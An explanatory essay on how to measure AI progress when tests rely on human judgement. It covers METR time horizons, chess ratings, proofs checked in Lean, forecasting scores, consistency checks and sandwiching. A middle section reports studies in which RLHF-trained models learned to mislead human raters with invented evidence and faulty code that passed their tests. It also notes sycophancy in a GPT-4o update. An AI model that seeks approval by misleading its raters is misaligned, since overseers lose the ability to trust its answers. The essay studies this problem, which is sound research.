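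The choice of measure matters, since Naam's ratio for OpenAI is four times as large when he uses the leading models as when he uses matching ones. The converted horizons also extend a relationship between ECI scores and task length beyond the tasks METR could use to check it, so part of the 33-fold gap could be an error in the conversion. An Anthropic lead might help explain the larger ratios, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares like with like. Naam had little Anthropic data. METR had studied the company's internal data earlier that month, but he says Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

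Impossible tasks shorten a model's 80% horizon proportionally much more than its 50% horizon. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, is given tasks of which 15% are impossible for anyone, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or data is missing. Its 50% horizon falls to about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and its 80% horizon to about 10 minutes. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. METR's suite contains few impossible tasks, since people have completed most of the tasks in it.

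This could explain much of the gap between 12 minutes and several hours, but it doesn't explain the 46% as well. If Naam used the same internal figure for both of his OpenAI ratios, the converted horizon for the matching models is about 6.6 hours. A model with that horizon should complete at least 80% of the feasible tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. For its overall success rate to be 46%, more than 40% of the tasks would have to be impossible, which seems high for work that researchers chose to hand over.

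Part of the gap may also come from how task length is measured rather than from what the models can do. METR's times come from people who are new to the work, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. If OpenAI's task lengths describe how long its own staff would need, the same job could count as two hours for METR and 30 minutes for OpenAI.

The remaining gap is probably real, as METR's findings on messy tasks suggested. At 50% success, it looks much smaller than Naam's headline ratios imply. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon of somewhat over two hours at OpenAI in late 2026, which is still quite useful but far short of 26.7 hours. GPT-5 had reached about three and a half hours on METR's tasks in August 2025. By that rough comparison, performance on the company's own work was more than a year behind performance on the benchmark.

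An average for the whole company also hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Two colleagues using the same agent for different tasks could reasonably disagree about whether it was any good. Success rates also depend on what counts as success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes earlier OpenAI data in which success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had to step in at least once, which doesn't happen in METR's tests.

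### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR published its own response to the shortage of hard tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It looked at public models' abilities in work that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The new tasks extend the chart's range, but their lengths are estimates. METR had the same weakness in January, when it had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks.

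The open-ended tasks matter because developers find reinforcement learning harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If METR tested only work that is easy to check, it could report fast progress that did not carry over to open-ended work.

In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

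The models had nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Anyone who counted only useful designs would have found none in either year and seen no progress. METR's researchers saw the improvement because they used a finer scale and knew the work well enough to tell a bad design from a nearly good one.

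That requires judges who are better at the task than the model. It also takes their time, since no program can grade the designs. The result is a few broad ratings, while the programming tasks produce more than a thousand scored runs. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

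## Judging work that is better than the judge could do

David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that tests that rely on human judgement, such as METR's open-ended ones, break down as models approach the level of the best humans. He thinks that in many fields AI could become far better than any person without anyone being able to tell.

To test a model that diagnoses disease, developers collect cases that experts have already judged and count how often the model agrees. When the experts are clearly better than the model, nearly every disagreement is the model's mistake. As the model catches up, more of the disagreements are the experts' mistakes, but the test still counts them against the model. Manheim imagines a model that finds a cancer that no human can see on the scan, which the test counts as a false alarm. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year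 later, the model was right, but someone would have to go back and check to discover this, which he thinks unlikely.

### When a better model gets a lower score

A test that marks some right answers wrong may still put models in the right order. Suppose doctors have labelled 1,000 scans as showing cancer or not, and 5% of the labels are wrong. A model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors', its expected score is

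score = 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a)

where a is the share of scans the model really gets right.

| Model | Really right | Score against the doctors' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, unrelated mistakes | 90% | 86.0% |
| Newer model, unrelated mistakes | 98% | 93.2% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 95.0% |
| Model that copies the doctors, mistakes included | 95% | 100% |

The scores of the first three models are too low, but their order is right. The copying model is less accurate than the newer model and the perfect one, yet it scores higher than both. So the ranking fails when a weaker model shares the mistakes of the people who wrote the answers. This could easily happen, because developers often train specialised medical systems on experts' labels.

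Tests of research judgement have the same weakness. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and its answer key records which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the key 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed with it 60% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure whether its other choices were bad or the researchers had missed something. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores a model's proposals by how closely they match what researchers went on to publish, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

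### How chess avoids the problem

Manheim's main example is chess in 1970, when the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Researchers could have measured progress by having grandmasters grade each program's moves, and he thinks this would have worked for decades. But by the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters chose were not always the ones that won. Ten years later, every engine was better than the best humans, so grandmasters' grades would have been meaningless.

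Playing against the engines would not have helped the grandmasters much either. Under the rating formula that Arena borrowed from chess, an engine rated 400 points above a grandmaster should score 91% against them, and one rated 800 points above should score 99%. In a ten-game match, the grandmaster can expect about one point against the weaker engine and a tenth of a point against the stronger one, so both matches would feel like crushing defeats. But if the two engines play each other, the stronger one should score 91%, and ten games will usually be enough to show which it is.

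People rank chess engines this way. Nobody has to understand why a move is good, because the rules determine who won. Manheim says the results showed that engines did not become much stronger than the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

Even this method works less well for the strongest engines, because they usually draw, and a draw counts as half a point for each side. If the better engine wins 10% of the games and draws the rest, it scores 55%, a gap of only 35 rating points. If it wins 2% and draws the rest, the gap is 7 points.

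Draws make the gap between two engines look small, but they don make it hard to detect. An engine that wins 10% of its games and draws the rest scores 55%, and it needs about 80 games for an 80% chance of showing that it is stronger. An engine that scores 55% without any draws needs about 780. To get more decisive games, organisers of engine matches often start from unbalanced openings and let each engine play both sides. This choice of openings can widen the rating gap between the same two engines. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most strong players believe, then once an engine is good enough never to lose, no successor can beat it, even one that analyses positions better.

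### Raters who approve wrong answers

Human judges may do worse than lose track of quality. If developers train a model to win people's approval, it may get better at looking right without getting better at being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

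One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward designed to match people's judgements of such arguments, and once with a reward designed to match votes from Chatbot Arena. The other model wrote computer programs. The researchers rewarded it when its programs passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that human raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

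Raters then judged answers to 250 questions of each kind, without knowing whether a model had produced them before or after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each argument. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
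|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved in any of the three experiments. After the first kind of training, the raters did worse than chance at choosing between two answers. They still used the full three minutes on the arguments and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

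The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. The models became more accurate, but human raters' approval either barely rose or fell.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on part of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and that this has happened in real products. In a similar case, users' ratings favoured OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, although it was a worse model.

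So the figures are poor evidence about what ordinary training does to a model, but they are still decent evidence about the raters, who read those answers and accepted many of the wrong ones. If a new model generation is more persuasive than the last, its higher approval ratings may not reflect better answers.

### Proofs that nobody can read

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, much as the rules of chess determine who won a game. Manheim concedes this, and expects that people will know when AI can prove things humans cannot. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the ones before.

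In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the model's explanation of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. No human referee could work through that, but checking the Lean version convinced some experts within two days.

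A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is much less work than following the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a related theorem that an OpenAI model proved in October. The paper containing the proof is 199 pages long, while the formal statement takes up nine lines and uses a standard definition.

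A proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so researchers have to rank models by counting the problems each one solves. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

Mathematicians noticed this gain at once. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses in the days after OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction". Mathematicians could easily see that something had changed without checking the proofs line by line, because they knew that people had tried these problems and failed.

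A count of solved problems is a rough measure of how much better one model is than another, because problems differ in difficulty and importance. djbinder ranks problems by how often papers mention them. Epoch AI sorts its own collection of open problems by significance using mathematicians' opinions (*About FrontierMath*), so its ranking still depends on human judgment. A count can also include problems that were not really open. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a public list between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier.

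A success rate depends on which problems the developer chose. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it received in October, whereas Leech and colleagues give a rate of 45% for an earlier announcement. This difference is not evidence that the model got worse. Once someone publishes a solution, the next model may learn it in training, so each problem can be a clean test only once. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's concern that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion".

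The fairest way to compare two generations would be to give both the same unsolved problems before anyone publishes an answer. Epoch AI's collection suits this purpose because a program can check a proposed solution, even though nobody knew a solution when Epoch AI set the problem. One problem asks for a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly.

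None of this measures whether a proof helps people understand anything. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI-generated proof of a problem from their own field. They suspected it was correct because repeated questioning of the AI had turned up no faults, but they had trouble seeing the idea behind it. They eventually decided it would be easiest to prove the result themselves. If a later model gave a shorter, clearer proof of the same theorem, a mathematician would see a big improvement that the checker would not detect.

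### Forecasts that events can grade

Forecasting also needs no expert judge, because the events themselves show who was right. A common scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty of

(p − x)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% will get an average penalty of 0.21, and one who says 60% will get 0.22. A reader who saw both forecasts in advance might have no idea which was better, but over many questions the scores would show it. The difference is so small compared with luck that it would take about 660 questions of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

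Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between people and AI systems and uses scoring rules based on the same principle. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Luck can strongly affect a single contest. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) gives a steadier comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

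This method tracked the bots up to the professionals' level, and it would keep working if they went beyond it. Scores could still reach a point where they can't improve, because some events are hard to predict. In the example, even a perfect forecaster gets a penalty of 0.21. The tie on Metaculus could mean that people and bots are both close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, or that both are equally far from it. Forecasts also can't be scored until after the event, so the method can't yet evaluate forecasts for 2050.

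### Beating the best human attempt

Researchers can also have human experts compete in a test instead of judging it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 experts and 20 AI models the same kinds of AI research problem, such as choosing training data for a model. At least two experts attempted each of the eight problems. The participants designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and a program scored the results on data the participants had not seen.

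The main measure is the computing time the best expert attempt needed to reach a certain score, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert attempt took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model gets a 2. Nobody had to judge whether the model's experiments looked sensible. Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably more efficient than the best expert on these problems.

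The ratio doesn't count progress a model makes after matching the expert's final score. If two models both match that score after 20 hours, each gets a 2, even if one then stops improving and the other doubles the score. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing recent models with Opus 5.0 and then converting the result, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index links distant models through shared tests.

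They also compare the quality of each model's final result with the expert's, regardless of computing time. By that measure, models have doubled their performance every 14.6 months, while their efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. Both figures come from the same runs, so recent progress looks fast or slow depending on whether models are compared with the expert on efficiency or on final results.

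Every model's ratio to the best expert also depends on how good that expert was, and would have been lower with a stronger recruit. The researchers also deliberately used problems that were easy to score. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, but it fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

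### Trials that a model passes or fails

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. Its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) says these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform against a well-defended company.

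Few methods show that two generations differ more clearly than a task only one of them can complete. If each model made only four attempts, a split of four successes to none would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The examiners don't have to understand every step the model took, as long as they can confirm that it reached the goal by permitted means.

But a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding does not show how large the underlying gain was, because a small gain per step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task, as in the earlier 50-step example. The trial also cannot separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, because neither can score any higher on it. The institute would need a harder network to rank them by success rate, and people would have to be able to build one.

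### Catching contradictions

Many kinds of work have no proof, winner or final outcome to judge them by, but people can sometimes still show that a model has made a mistake. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for answers that cannot all be right. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the contradiction doesn't show which.

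Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays chess better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They gave it pairs of positions that should have the same rating, such as the same position with the colours swapped.

| Change to the position | Pairs tested | Ratings more than 0.1 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected (no pawns) | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
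| Engine's recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

A beginner can see that a reflected board is the same position, and so can catch these mistakes. The checks also give a minimum size for the error. If Leela rates a position at 0.5 and its mirror image at −0.2, at least one of the ratings must be off by 0.35 or more.

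People can find similar contradictions by following an engine's advice. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes players who spent hours solving a puzzle, then found that the engine Stockfish recommended a different solution. When they played through Stockfish's moves one by one, its evaluation changed, and the recommended line turned out to be a draw.

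Passing such checks proves much less than failing them. An engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all four tests in the table and be useless. A new model that contradicts itself less often than the old one may be better, or may only make more consistent mistakes. Leela did fail less often when it was stronger, between a third and a sixth as often with eight times as much search. Researchers could see this connection because they had another way of knowing which version was stronger, which they would lack in a field with no games to play.

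### Sandwiching

Another approach tests whether a method of judging works before anyone has to rely on it. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 under the name "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task that places the model between non-experts, who are less capable than it is, and experts, who can still tell which answers are right. The non-experts try to reach the right answers with AI help, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts'. If the non-experts come close, the method lets people supervise a model more capable than they are.

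*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reported encouraging early results. People who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than people without help.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used questions from the same reading test as Wen and colleagues. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers, and human judges who could not read the full passage picked the right one 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges, whereas more persuasive answers misled judges in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. The most likely reason is that a debate includes a reply, so a judge who misses a false claim may still see the other side point it out.

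Sandwiching cannot directly measure a gain beyond all experts, because it needs the experts' answers for scoring. Researchers can repeat the test with stronger and stronger models and see whether the non-experts keep up. If they do, there is more reason to trust the same method with a model that has overtaken the experts. But a method could work at every level that experts can check and still fail soon afterwards, which these tests could not predict.

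### Where Manheim's argument holds

The argument is right about tests whose answer key is human opinion, but it fails for tests whose answers can be checked against facts. It also overstates how much judging work well depends on being able to do it. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a study in which former journal editors compared reviews of unpublished research papers. In the large majority of cases, they preferred the AI's review to one by a well-paid expert. People can often recognise a good criticism that they would not have thought of. But there is no answer key for these reviews, so the editors' preference is open to the same doubts as any other vote.

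The line is hard to draw because human opinion can determine whether outcomes are measured. In Manheim's hardest case, a model recommends a treatment that doctors believe is harmful but is actually safer and more effective than theirs. A randomized trial could in principle settle the matter by comparing how many patients recover under each treatment, without anyone needing to understand the model's reasons. But doctors and ethics committees decide which trials may go ahead, and they would probably refuse one that looked dangerous to them.

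Driving has a milder version of the same problem. Manheim says that self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers, so people can tell that they are safer. But the cars have to obey speed limits, so nobody learns how much better they are at driving, including whether they could drive safely at speeds no human could manage.

His argument is strongest for work that never produces a clear outcome, such as a philosophical argument or a decision about which problems are worth studying. Every research job involves such decisions. TasteVal can show that a model solves a given research problem more efficiently than an expert, but Jaffe and Sherburn point out that it does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.
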